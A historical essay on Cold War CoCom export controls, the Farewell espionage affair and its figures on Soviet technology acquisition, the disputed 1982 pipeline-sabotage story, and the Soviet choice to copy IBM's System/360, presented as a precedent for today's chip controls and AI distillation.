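# Cold War export controls and Soviet copying: the CoCom record as a precedent for chip controls and distillation

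## What CoCom restricted and how its effect can be judged

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was an informal body in which the United States and its allies agreed on which goods and technology to keep from communist states. It operated from 1950 to 1994. During those years the Soviet Union bought, smuggled, stole and copied much of what CoCom's members were trying to withhold, so CoCom's record is the usual precedent for judging whether export controls can hold back a rival that can also copy and smuggle. The question has returned because the United States now restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, while distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, offers a new way to copy.

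### A committee without a treaty

By 1948 American diplomats were trying to persuade Western Europe to join a common embargo, and in November 1949 the governments involved agreed on a framework. The military case for the embargo grew stronger over the next few years. Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* recounts how NATO stopped trying to match the Soviet bloc in troops and tanks and chose to rely on better weapons. That strategy required NATO to keep its technology from the Soviet bloc and to continue developing new technology.

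CoCom's first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Near the end of CoCom's existence, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, counted seventeen participants, including Spain and Australia. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland stayed out to protect their neutrality, although Sweden and Switzerland cooperated informally.

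In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment (1979) doubted that CoCom's members had ever put their understanding in writing. They had a gentlemen's agreement to follow rules that they adopted unanimously. CoCom could not punish anyone, and each government enforced the rules, or failed to, under its own law. American aid held the group together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off aid to any country that shipped restricted goods east, but no president ever carried out the threat. By the mid-1950s the trade was worth more than the aid.

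Members disbanded CoCom in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is much looser. Participants share a control list and exchange information, but each decides alone what to sell (Lind and Mastanduno 2025, *Hard Then, Harder Now*).

CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list because it covered dual-use technology (goods or know-how with both civilian and military uses), such as computers, jet engines and machine tools. Within that list, members needed the committee's permission to sell List I items, could sell List II items up to a set quantity, and could sell List III items freely as long as they monitored the end use and reported the sale.

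The lists were secret, but researchers reconstructed their approximate length from national lists and private interviews. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, fell to 118 by July 1958, and stood at 149 in 1976. These counts are a poor measure of strictness, because by the 1970s most changes were updates to technical descriptions. A computer that needed permission one year might no longer need it a few years later, even if no item had been removed from the list.

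### One machine, one licence

Suppose that in 1977 an American firm wants to sell a computer-controlled grinding machine to a bearing plant near Moscow. The steps in this hypothetical sale follow the procedure that the Office of Technology Assessment described, with details from the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), which a task force of company executives and government officials wrote for the Pentagon.

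1. The firm finds the machine on the Commodity Control List, the American list of restricted goods, and applies to the Department of Commerce for a validated licence. It attaches an end-use statement in which the Soviet buyer declares what the machine is for.
2. Commerce consults other departments, the Pentagon in particular. Officials look at the machine's specifications, the buyer, the declared use and whether the plant could get an equivalent from somewhere outside CoCom. In the mid-1970s Commerce received more than 200 licence applications a day. Some 20 to 25 of them concerned communist countries, and officials settled only about 35 percent of those within three weeks.
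3. Because the machine is also on CoCom's List I, an American licence is not enough. The firm needs an exception, a one-time waiver of the embargo. The State Department chairs a working group with Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, while the CIA advises. If they cannot agree, the case climbs to deputy assistant secretaries and then to assistant secretaries.
4. The American delegation submits the request in Paris, where members meet every week. The rules allow 18 days for a decision, then an automatic two weeks more, then weekly extensions if the requesting country wants them. A single objection is enough to block the sale.
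5. If the members approve, the machine can go. If they refuse, the American government can still declare a "national interest exception" and ship it anyway. Governments did this only about a dozen times in thirty years, and more often they kept an awkward case away from the committee altogether.
6. Once the machine has arrived, nobody checks it very closely. Large computers came with resident staff from the seller and monthly accounts of how the buyer used them, but by 1976 officials had applied such safeguards only to computers and inertial navigation equipment. For a grinding machine the West had the signed statement. One American official conceded that such letters might achieve little, but said "it makes us feel good" to receive them.

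A French firm exporting a French-made machine with American parts also needed an American licence, because US law controlled re-exports. The French resented this and suspected that the US government used licensing delays to help American competitors.

Most requests for exceptions succeeded. CoCom members turned down 12 of 1,380 in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. The United States also made the most requests, about half of the total, chiefly because American firms dominated the computer market. The refusal rate, below 3 percent in both years, is weak evidence that the embargo was a formality, because firms that expected a refusal had little reason to apply, and nobody counted the sales they never attempted. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, members agreed to propose no more exceptions for the Soviet Union.

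### The Bucy report and keystone equipment

The 1976 study is better known as the Bucy report, after its chairman J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. His task force thought that officials spent most of their time on the specifications of finished products, when the main danger lay in design and manufacturing know-how, "the detail of how to do things". Unlike a country that only buys a computer, one that learns to make computers can make better ones later, and nobody can take the knowledge back.

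Subcommittees for airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices (the field that includes microchips) each ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. All four gave the top rating to turnkey factories, which a foreign contractor builds and hands over ready to run, and to licences with extensive teaching. Trade exhibits and sales literature came last, and selling a product without detailed operating and maintenance data ranked only slightly higher. The underlying rule was that sellers had to work at transferring technology, over years of questions and answers with a competent buyer. The subcommittees thought reverse engineering, which means working out how to make a product by studying a finished example, was "rarely" an effective way to discover current manufacturing methods.

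The task force did want tight controls on keystone equipment, which is a manufacturing, inspection or test machine that completes a production line and lets the owner use the whole of it. If every other tool on the line is general-purpose and easy to buy, the line's ability to make strategic goods depends on that one machine. A National Academies panel, in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987), cited precision grinders for ball bearings, which the Soviets had bought legally, as an example of a machine that makes a large difference even in small numbers.

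Bucy's group wanted export controls to preserve the United States' lead time, measured in years, and did not expect them to deny a technology forever. If Soviet industry was on the same path and a few steps behind, it would catch up anyway as knowledge spread, so the group advised officials to weigh what a sale would add against what the buyer would soon have without it. The group advised them to refuse to release any key element of a technology when American firms had made a jump that others could not yet follow.

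The ranking rested on practitioners' judgement, and the task force itself called it arbitrary and warned against treating it as a measurement. Most of the subcommittee's members were executives from companies that sold high-technology products, and they stood to benefit from a recommendation to free most products from control. But they also knew well how hard it was to start up a production line. The 1987 panel, which had access to intelligence evidence, reached a similar view of copying for many types of goods. It noted that American companies needed great care and considerable time to duplicate a product in their own foreign subsidiaries, even with every process detail in hand.

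Congress wrote the Bucy task force's recommendations into the Export Administration Act of 1979. The task force had asked for shorter lists, but know-how has no clear boundary between civilian and military use, and Lind and Mastanduno argue that the new emphasis on it widened American controls. European governments objected that they had no legal power over the sale of know-how, and that one could not separate a technology from the product.

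### Espionage, diversion and legal sale

The 1987 panel strictly distinguished three channels through which Western technology reached the Soviet bloc. Espionage is covert work to obtain classified information or hardware relevant to military systems. Diversion is the illegal shipment of controlled but unclassified goods to a user no government has approved. Legal sale is open trade, with a licence where the law requires one. The Soviet intelligence services used the illegal channels to collect what the defence industries requested, and also took whatever was openly available.

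A licence system directly controls legal sales from participating countries. It does not affect espionage, because spies obtain technology without applying for a licence. The panel thought espionage was the most significant channel. It concluded that Soviet success at spying could not justify new restrictions on dual-use trade, a point that advocates of tighter controls tended to leave out.

Diversion falls in between, because licensing makes it a crime, creates records and forces the smuggler to pay middlemen, but goods are hard to follow once they have left the first shipper. In July 1986 American investigators uncovered a shipment of computers and related equipment, worth tens of millions of dollars, that had travelled through Belgium to a Turkish buyer in Austria. Authorities seized it in Austria, but some components had reportedly already gone on to the Soviet Union. A later National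 Academies report, *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology* (1991), treats separately the case in which the manufacturer knowingly sells to the forbidden customer, as in the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale of milling machines, although this is also diversion under the 1987 definition.

The Soviet Union could also bypass the controls legally by buying from suppliers outside them. From 1969, Congress wanted licensing officials to consider foreign availability, which is the target's ability to get an equivalent item from such a supplier. This concern grew as technology spread. Before CoCom lifted controls on most personal computers in 1990, a Soviet buyer could already get machines made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea if they contained no controlled American parts. By then, according to the 1991 panel, diversion and legal purchases in third countries accounted for most successful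 acquisitions.

### Four questions for each case

Judging the effect of controls in a particular case requires knowing what the West denied, what the Soviets obtained anyway, what they absorbed, and what would probably have happened without controls. Absorbing a technology here means putting it into reliable production, spreading it and improving on it, which is much more than owning a sample.

An early embargo illustrates these questions, though it came from NATO and not CoCom. In November 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling large-diameter steel pipe for the Friendship pipeline, which was to carry Soviet oil to Eastern Europe. West Germany forced its companies to cancel signed contracts, so the denial was real. But Britain, Italy and Japan went on selling similar pipe. The embargo also encouraged the Soviets to expand their own pipemaking, which is a kind of absorption.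 On the last question, the Office of Technology Assessment put the delay to the pipeline at only a year, but did not show how it reached that figure.

That last question is always the hardest, because answering it means estimating what would have happened without CoCom. European and Japanese officials told the same office in 1979 that a world without CoCom would differ, "but not much". Their governments would still have blocked arms sales, and the Soviets had few exports with which to pay for more Western goods. These officials mostly disliked the dual-use controls, so they probably underestimated CoCom's effect.

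The number of years by which Soviet technology trailed does not by itself show whether the controls worked. The 1987 panel put the gap at 5 to 10 years on average for most dual-use technologies and saw no sign that it was closing, but a planned economy that was bad at using new technology would produce such a gap, just as effective controls would. Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, gives an example in which denial played no part: Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, and years later a 1975 survey found that 85 percent of design offices still copied drawings by hand. The panel also suspected that acquiring foreign technology might have preserved or widened the Soviet lag, since what arrived was generally out of date. It is more informative to check whether the Soviets trailed just as far in goods that they could buy freely, in which case controls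 do not explain the gap. Controls probably mattered if the Soviets caught up quickly whenever the rules relaxed.

Smuggled machines do not by themselves prove that the embargo was useless. The known cases are the ones investigators caught, which may not be typical, and tougher enforcement tends to uncover more of them. The 1987 panel thought that losing a few units of most products, other than keystone equipment, was unlikely to have much military significance. Smuggling should also be compared with open sale, where the buyer could get as many machines as it could afford and have the maker's engineers teach their use. The Defense Science Board rated processing equipment with know-how above the same equipment without it, so even a successful smuggler might have obtained less than an ordinary customer.

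## The Farewell documents and the Soviet acquisition programme

Until 1981 Western governments knew mainly about the smugglers and agents they had caught. That year a KGB officer in Moscow began giving France internal KGB reports on what Western technology Soviet industry had requested, what it had received and how useful it had judged the acquisitions. Many of the figures still cited in arguments about Soviet copying originated in these reports.

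### Vladimir Vetrov

*Farewell Dossier* (Oleson 2024) traces the affair to a car accident. Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer and KGB officer serving in Paris, drove drunk into a lamp post in 1970 and asked a friend, Jacques Prévost, to help him hide it from his superiors. Prévost worked for the electronics firm Thomson-CSF and also for the DST, the French counter-espionage service. Vetrov went home at the end of that year to a job in Directorate T, the scientific branch of KGB foreign intelligence, where he evaluated material sent in by its officers abroad, known as Line X. Ten years later he contacted Prévost and offered to spy. He had become disillusioned with Soviet life, and one French officer thought he also resented his stalled career. He did not want money or a new life in the West.

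The DST's job was to catch spies in France, so it was poorly equipped to run one in Moscow. It relied first on a French businessman and then on a military attaché, whose wife swapped shopping baskets at a market with Vetrov, whom the French called Farewell. The CIA provided a camera concealed in a pen. The main first-hand account from the American side is *Duping the Soviets*, by Gus Weiss, who was an economist on the US National Security Council staff. It puts the haul at 4,000 documents, whereas Oleson counts 4,000 pages. The papers listed the Soviet organisations that collected technology and summarised Directorate T's goals, successes and unfilled requests. They also named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations and gave over 100 leads to the agents those officers had recruited.

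In July 1981 President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source at a summit in Ottawa, and the material went through Vice President Bush to the CIA. Weiss had suspected for years that the Soviets were collecting American technology according to a plan, but intelligence officials had told him there was no evidence of one. The material gave him that evidence, though his earlier suspicion meant he was not a neutral reader of it.

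The published accounts disagree on several dates. *How the Secrets Moved East* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1997), the third account in the table, draws on interviews with former KGB and Reagan administration officials.

| | Weiss | Air & Space Forces Magazine | Oleson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of Directorate T | 1970 | Line X dates from the 1930s | 1970, from a department set up in 1963 |
| Vetrov stabs his mistress and kills a man | About January 1982 | November 1982 | By February 1982 |
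| Prison sentence | Not given | 15 years | 12 years |
| Execution for espionage | 1983 | Probably late 1983 | January 1983 |

The conflict over when Directorate T began is mostly about names. The KGB had a Tenth Department for scientific intelligence from 1963 and upgraded it to Directorate T in 1970, but a SpyTalk article also uses the later name for the 1963 unit. Early 1982 is the better date for the stabbing, because Weiss was working with the material at the time and the deliveries stopped that February. The KGB first treated Vetrov as an ordinary murderer and only later found out that he had spied. The date of his execution is less certain, because the accounts depend on what KGB officers and a defector said afterwards.

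### From a ministry's request to a graded result

In September 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense published *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), usually called the white paper, which contained much of what Western governments had learned. The CIA had probably written it. Robert Gates, who ran the agency's analysis, sent out copies the same day, and in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985) he told the recipients they might find "the graphics and style familiar".

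One example in the white paper is a Soviet request from the early 1980s for the Fairchild/Xincom tester, an American machine that checks whether memory chips work. The Ministry of the Electronics Industry asked the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) for one sample and its documents. The VPK was a small group of ministers and top executives from the defence industries who coordinated all Soviet weapons development. Each year it turned requests from the design bureaus of 12 industries into lists of "requirements", some of which named the Western company, or even the person, that had the item.

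The VPK gave the tester the code B-I, meaning that the tester would substantially cut the time and cost of producing new weapons. A higher code, A-I, was for technology needed to solve a problem in a future weapon, such as the digital memory for a cruise missile's computer. The VPK then set a maximum price of 4.5 million rubles, or about $12.6 million at the white paper's conversion rate, from a national fund of half a billion rubles a year. The 1997 magazine account describes this fund as money for salaries and bribes, but the Pentagon's analysts describe it as a reserve for buying single examples of hardware and documents.

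The VPK then chose a collector. It could assign a requirement to the KGB, to the GRU (Soviet military intelligence), to at least four other Soviet agencies or to the East European services, which the Soviet Union paid partly in weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). For the tester it chose the KGB and the Ministry of Foreign Trade. A declassified intelligence paper from the National Archives describes the Technical Center of the State Committee for Science and Technology as the clearing house for requests, acquired items and the ministries' reports. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the State Committee also spent scarce foreign currency on legal purchases and, when those failed, asked the intelligence services to get the item secretly.

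The collectors obtained a tester, and Soviet engineers copied its design concepts, which saved several hundred man-years of work by the white paper's estimate. At the end of the cycle, the ministries graded what they had received. The VPK combined their evaluations in an annual report that also listed the number of documents and samples, the rubles saved, and the number of requirements met at each priority level. The report went to the head of the government and the Communist Party's Central Committee, with copies to the collecting agencies' headquarters.

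A second programme obtained machines in quantity for direct use in factories. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran it through smugglers such as the West German Richard Mueller. It was administered separately, and the VPK's statistics do not cover it, although its purchases were probably worth far more money.

### How the collectors worked

The KGB's Directorate T probably had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. The GRU had about 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom collected technology as part of their job. For some industries, it met two to ten times as many requirements as the KGB, which analysts attributed to its scientific outlook, bolder style and wider choice of cover jobs. Vetrov could name the KGB's collectors but was poorly placed to expose the GRU's.

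Much of the collecting was legal. From 1972 Soviet specialists toured American companies and laboratories under new cooperation agreements. Weiss thought about a third of one 100-member agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. The heads of the Soviet computer and electronics industry once got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary, which left the Pentagon too little time to object.

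American analysts estimated that about 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents the VPK programme obtained each year were unclassified. NASA reports were the most important unclassified source on aerospace, and Soviet engineers used them to design a space shuttle very like the American one. The VPK also picked out at least 35 scientific conferences in advance as sources of information on particular military problems. According to the CIA's 1982 report, a defector from an East European intelligence service said that the service did not often have to recruit American scientists, because "they are so talkative".

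### What the programme claimed to have achieved

During the Soviet Union's tenth five-year plan, from 1976 to 1980, the collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requirements, bringing in over 30,000 pieces of hardware and more than 400,000 documents. The intelligence services and their East European partners met 60 to 70 percent of the satisfied requirements. The Soviets graded 5 to 10 percent of the satisfied requirements as most significant for military research, and these services met about 90 percent of those.

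The sources give three different success rates, which measure different things. The white paper reports that collectors met about one-third of requirements each year, wholly or partly, and that the rest stayed on the list. The National Academies panel of 1987 described the 3,500 fully satisfied requirements as 50 percent of the five-year total. Weiss wrote that Line X had fulfilled "two-thirds to three-fourths" of its collection requirements, but did not give a period or say whether partial success counted.

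The first two rates are easy to reconcile. If 3,500 was half, there were about 7,000 separate requirements in the plan period, and many would have appeared on more than one annual list because the VPK reapproved unmet requests. A third of the requests on a list could therefore succeed in any single year while half of all requests succeeded in the end. Weiss's higher figure could come from counting partial successes, counting only Line X's assignments, or following a batch of requests for longer. If a third of the requests still open succeed each year, about 70 percent will have succeeded after three years. Weiss did not give his calculation, so these are only possible explanations. The 50 percent figure is safer to quote for the whole programme because its period and standard of success are known.

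The ministries also reported how much they had saved by skipping research. The ministry for armour and electro-optics and the aviation ministry claimed savings of almost half a billion rubles over the five years. American analysts valued the equivalent research at $800 million, or more than 100,000 man-years. Claimed savings across all the industries came to 1.4 billion rubles. For example, the Soviets credited documentation on the radar of the American F-18 fighter with saving five years and 35 million rubles on a new generation of fighter radars.

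The man-year figure is the weakest of these because it is an American conversion, not a Soviet count. It implies about 5,000 rubles per man-year. At that rate the F-18 documents would have saved 7,000 man-years, but the same analysts put the manpower part of that saving at only "over a thousand". The savings also cannot be compared with the purchasing fund to calculate a profit, because the half billion rubles a year was a reserve that the VPK may not have spent, and the savings covered only some of the acquisitions.

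Everyone who supplied figures for the VPK's annual report benefited from high ones. The KGB and the GRU reported to the leaders who set their budgets, and Line X officers boasted that the value of what they brought in sometimes exceeded the whole KGB's annual budget. A ministry that had asked for an expensive item had little reason to admit it was useless, particularly if it wanted more the next year. The number of requirements was growing by about 15 percent a year. The National Academies panel warned that the reports might be exaggerated because of these incentives.

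The Pentagon's analysts acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings but still judged these estimates conservative. They pointed out that the figures seemed to leave out capital costs, and that the ministries counted a saving only in the year of the acquisition, even if it lasted longer. These reasons concern what the ministries counted and do not rule out that a manager might have invented the saved time.

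According to the white paper, about half of the hardware and 20 percent of the documents went into improving military equipment. In the early 1980s some 5,000 military research projects a year benefited from the material. It raised the technical level of several thousand of these but changed the technical approach of only about a hundred. The analysts also conceded that the basic time needed to field an advanced Soviet weapon had stayed about the same. Apparently the Soviets used the research time they saved to make weapons more sophisticated rather than to deploy them sooner.

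The VPK's lists also bear on the Bucy report's advice to control know-how more tightly than products. Most requirements were for hardware alone, and in the late 1970s the collectors acquired about 700 embargoed dual-use products a year, largely manufacturing and test equipment. The white paper concluded that protecting dual-use products mattered as much as protecting design know-how. But the lists show what Soviet engineers thought they could get, and experience of running a production line is harder to order from a spy than a tester with a model number and a price. The lists do support the Bucy task force's concern about keystone equipment, because they included many such machines.

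### What the 70 percent figure measures

People who argued about export controls in the 1980s often cited a figure of 70 percent. According to the National Academies panel, the Soviets estimated that about 70 percent of the items they had acquired in the West were subject to national security export controls. The white paper that the panel was summarising applied the figure only to the acquisitions that the Soviets had judged most significant to their military research. It also counted classified material and anything else under "some control by Western governments", not just items under export controls. It said these items were "probably" controlled, which suggests that American analysts, rather than the Soviets, had categorised them.

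The share was much lower for the programme as a whole, at least among documents. About 10,000 of the 100,000 documents collected each year were classified, and between 10 and 20 percent of the other 90,000 were under proprietary, export or other controls. Together these made up roughly 19 to 28 percent of the total. The 1997 magazine account broadened another figure in the same way when it claimed that about 60 percent of the technology was stolen from the United States. In the white paper, 60 percent is the American-made share of the most significant items, wherever the Soviets got them.

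The 70 percent figure shows that Western governments had identified and restricted most of what Soviet weapons designers valued most, and that the Soviets got these items anyway. It does not measure how many restricted items they failed to get, because it counts only what they acquired. A high share is also to be expected from a programme like this under any system of controls, because the Soviets did not need spies to get items that were freely on sale.

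The panel noticed that the share was much the same under the relatively loose controls of 1976–80 as under the tighter ones of the early 1980s. This is weak evidence that the tighter controls failed, because a percentage can stay constant while the quantity behind it rises or falls, and longer control lists would have raised the share even if the Soviets had collected the same things. The unmet requests are better evidence that Western defences worked to some extent. The Pentagon's analysts took the two-thirds of requests that went unfilled each year as a strong sign that security measures and export controls had an effect, though they could not separate the effect of the controls from that of locked safes and counter-espionage.

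### Expulsions, controls and doubters

At first the CIA showed the papers to only a handful of people, because Vetrov was still supplying material. When Western governments acted, they began with the officers he had named. William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent his deputy to brief NATO governments, and Weiss reported that about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources were expelled or compromised as a result. France alone expelled 47 officials. The white paper counts 141 Soviet expulsions from 25 countries in 1983. Oleson gives larger numbers, with another 150 Line X officers expelled outside France and 200 more whom the KGB withdrew before anyone could arrest them. These totals probably overlap, so they should not be added together.

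Weiss thought that the expulsions had destroyed the core of Soviet technology collection and that it never recovered. He was probably right about Line X in Europe, but his claim is doubtful for the programme as a whole, because the GRU, the trade ministry and the East European services also collected for the VPK, and Weiss himself noted that some GRU officers escaped expulsion. The VPK expected to satisfy more than 5,000 requirements in 1981–85, up from 3,500 in the previous five years. If that projection came from Vetrov's papers, it predates the expulsions and cannot show whether collection fell afterwards.

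Western governments also tightened controls. They added selected items to the CoCom list, strengthened customs enforcement, screened visiting scientists from the Soviet bloc and warned companies about Soviet methods. The CIA set up a centre for intelligence on technology transfer. In January 1983 Reagan approved a directive on relations with the Soviet Union. Weiss recalled that its drafters emphasised preventing the loss of technology because of Vetrov's reports.

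Some in Washington questioned the alarm. According to Kenneth DeGraffenreid, who studied the files for the National Security Council, the FBI concluded that others were overstating the losses. Pentagon technology experts argued that further limits on openness would slow American weapons research. The National Academies panel examined a separate Pentagon study that tried to estimate the monetary value of the technology the Soviets had acquired, and found its method and conclusions unconvincing.

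Officials on the other side of the argument had reason to present the losses as large, because the administration wanted stricter controls and the men who published the figures were campaigning for them. John McMahon, deputy director of the CIA, complained in a talk whose text survives with *Letter to John McMahon from Anne Keatley* that his analysts worked hard to learn about Soviet weapons "only to have them end up being ours". Early estimates also varied. *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, a 1984 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, attributed about 70 percent of the most significant acquisitions to the KGB and GRU. A year later the white paper attributed 90 percent to those two agencies and the East European services combined.

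### The doctored products

The CIA learned from Vetrov's list of unfilled requests what the Soviets would try to get next. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to Casey that the United States let Line X obtain altered versions of some of these items. The products would look genuine and pass inspection on arrival, but fail later. Casey liked the idea and Reagan approved it. The CIA handled operations overseas and the FBI handled those in the United States, while American companies helped prepare the goods.

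Weiss wrote that altered computer chips went into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He also wrote that the Pentagon contributed misleading information on stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft. Oleson repeats a more detailed story from the historian Derek Leebaert, in which the president of Texas Instruments let the Soviets intercept one of the company's chip testers in Rotterdam after technicians had modified it to work normally for the first few months.

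Weiss told Casey that the United States could not lose even if a double agent revealed the plan. He reasoned that the Soviets, already suspicious, would question and reject everything Line X collected, including the genuine goods. Inspection on arrival would not reassure them, because the Americans had designed the products to pass it. Engineers would have to test each item for months or do without it. Copying increased the risk, because a hidden fault in a design would reappear in every unit built from it. The Americans could therefore reduce the value of the whole collection by doctoring only a few items.

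The logic is sound, but there is little evidence that things turned out this way. Weiss wrote that the programme was very successful and that the Soviets never detected it. If they never detected it, they had no reason to distrust their stolen goods, and the second benefit never occurred. Later accounts contradict this. In a 2004 newspaper column, reprinted in the Taipei Times, William Safire wrote that all the software the KGB had stolen over the years suddenly became suspect, which delayed the work of thousands of technicians. He cited no Soviet source. Oleson relies on an online documentary for the claim that the American traitors Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen gave the KGB hints of the operation.

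At least one success on Weiss's list is doubtful. He included the Soviet space shuttle, which he called a rejected NASA design. But the white paper describes Soviet engineers using unclassified NASA documents on the American shuttle from the mid-1970s, years before the deception began. Those documents, rather than the CIA's deception, could explain why the two shuttles looked alike.

### Whether doctored software blew up a pipeline

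The most famous story about the operation is that it caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. In his own 1996 article in the CIA's journal, Weiss mentioned flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but nothing about software or an explosion.

The account of the explosion comes from Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who had worked with Weiss on the National Security Council staff. In his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004), Reed wrote that the KGB had tried to steal pipeline control software from a Canadian company after the United States refused to sell it. According to Reed, the CIA, forewarned by Vetrov's papers, had added hidden code, so the program ran the pipeline properly at first and then reset the pumps and valves to produce pressures the welds could not withstand. He called the result the largest non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space. He wrote that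 American monitors feared a missile launch or a small nuclear detonation until Weiss told colleagues not to worry, and that Weiss did not tell him why for another 20 years.

Safire, a friend of Weiss from the Nixon administration, brought the story to a mass audience in February 2004, a month before the book came out. He dated the explosion to June 1982 and put its force at three kilotons. Weiss had died a few months before Safire wrote and could not confirm or correct the story. Safire quoted Reed, and Reed's explanation of the blast came from Weiss, so the two accounts do not corroborate each other.

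The political scientist Thomas Rid examined the story in his 2012 article *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, which Oleson quotes. Rid found no media reports from 1982 confirming the explosion, although news of other Soviet pipeline accidents got out in the early 1980s. He concluded that the evidence was too thin to count the case as a proven success for a logic bomb, code that lies dormant until a set condition triggers it. The American government has released nothing that confirms the story. Oleson also reports that a former KGB official denied it and thought Reed and Weiss had confused their facts. The denial deserves limited weight because it reached Oleson second-hand and the KGB had its own reputation to protect. A rival explanation, that an engineer kept raising the pressure in a leaking pipe until a passing train ignited the gas, comes from a single anonymous source.

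The chronology is also a problem. Reed said the hidden code let the pipeline run for four or five months before it acted. If the explosion happened in June 1982, the Soviets must have had the software running by January or February, but Weiss first took the idea to Casey in January. That would have left only a few weeks for the CIA to win approval, alter the program and get it to the KGB, and for the Soviets to install it. Some versions put the explosion in April, which is even harder to fit, while others put it as late as the end of October, which would leave enough time.

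The accounts also conflict on whether the pipeline was operating. Safire recalled that Germany and Britain were still financing the line from Siberia to Western Europe in 1981. Oleson at one point describes it as under construction, but elsewhere writes that it was already operating and that the explosion interrupted deliveries to Western buyers, at a cost of billions in hard currency. A line still being built could not have lost that much trade, so an explosion in mid-1982 would have had to be on an older pipeline or on a section under test.

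This does not rule out sabotage. Weiss may have left out what was still secret, and flawed turbines could have done damage without a spectacular fire. His account is reasonable evidence that the United States supplied doctored goods, because he proposed the operation and described it in the CIA's own journal. The claim of an explosion rests on a story that Reed told more than 20 years later, and historians should treat it as unproven unless satellite data, CIA records or Soviet pipeline records emerge to support it.

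## IBM-compatible mainframes and supercomputers

From the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies developed a family of mainframes, the large general-purpose computers of the period, that could run programs written for IBM machines. This was the largest Soviet project for copying a Western product, and it relied more on technical documents, many of them public, than on stolen machines. Meanwhile, the United States restricted exports of the fastest scientific computers much more tightly, and Soviet institutes never built enough of their own to do without Western ones. The difference in results is informative because the same committee, spies and factories were involved in both cases.

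### Choosing a foreign design

The Soviet Union's first stored-program computer, the MESM, ran in 1951, only two years after the first British one. By the mid-1960s, though, some thirty plants were making a dozen or so models that could not run each other's programs. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, describes customers who had to maintain the hardware themselves and altered it so much that even owners of the same model had trouble sharing programs. Most of the machines were suited to engineering calculations, and few were good at the record-keeping for which economic planners now wanted computers.

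IBM's answer to this problem was System/360, a family of compatible computers announced in 1964. A customer who outgrew a small model could move to a larger one and keep the old programs and data. At about the same time, Soviet designers brought out their own compatible family, the Ural-10 series, but it was hard to program and poorly suited to data processing. Factories probably made no more than 1,000 machines across its three models, while IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360 machines by 1970.

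The strongest domestic alternative was the BESM line of scientific computers, from Sergei Lebedev's Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow. The BESM-6 performed about a million operations per second, and until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in series production. But it was a single model, and the planners wanted a range of small and large machines that could run the same software. In 1966 the radio ministry asked Lebedev's institute to plan such a range. V. K. Levin took over the pilot project the following year. He recalled in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers* that the institute produced a report of about fifty pages and was sceptical of the idea of software compatibility.

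In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended the System/360 design so that the new computers could use IBM's software. The main doubt was whether anyone could reproduce the design under a strict embargo, without steady access to the original documents, or whether it would be better to "improve" it. The commission insisted on exact reproduction because departures from the design would prevent the computers from running IBM's software. The country lacked software most of all, and Dorodnitsyn reported in 1969 that the Soviet stock was roughly where the American stock had been in 1960. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, written by the programme's later chief designer, V. V. Przhijalkovskiy, another reason for the choice was that Soviet mathematicians had found that System/360 programs took up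 only a third to two-thirds of the memory that similar programs needed on the BESM-6.

The argument started again in 1969, and the rival proposal also relied on foreign designs. Bashir Rameev, who had created the Ural machines, wanted to follow the British firm ICL and the German firm Siemens, which made computers under licence from IBM's American competitor RCA and were willing to help. Soviet officials considered buying licences from both firms until the end of that year, but according to Levin the foreign currency did not arrive in time. In December 1969 ministers and senior scientists confirmed the IBM design, and Rameev left the project.

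Accounts of when the Soviets decided to follow IBM differ by about five years. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that a senior Academy of Sciences official had leaked the decision about ten years earlier, whereas the official history dated the decision to December 1969. The dates probably refer to different stages, from an early intention through the 1967 recommendation to the final confirmation.

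Levin and Przhijalkovskiy were both on the winning side, so their recollections favour it. But Goodman, an American academic writing at the time, also gave IBM's software as a main reason. He added that the East Germans were already following IBM's design on their own and that East European users liked their imported IBM machines. By 1969 Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland had joined the project, with varying enthusiasm. It was officially called the Unified System, or ES, and popularly known as Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series".

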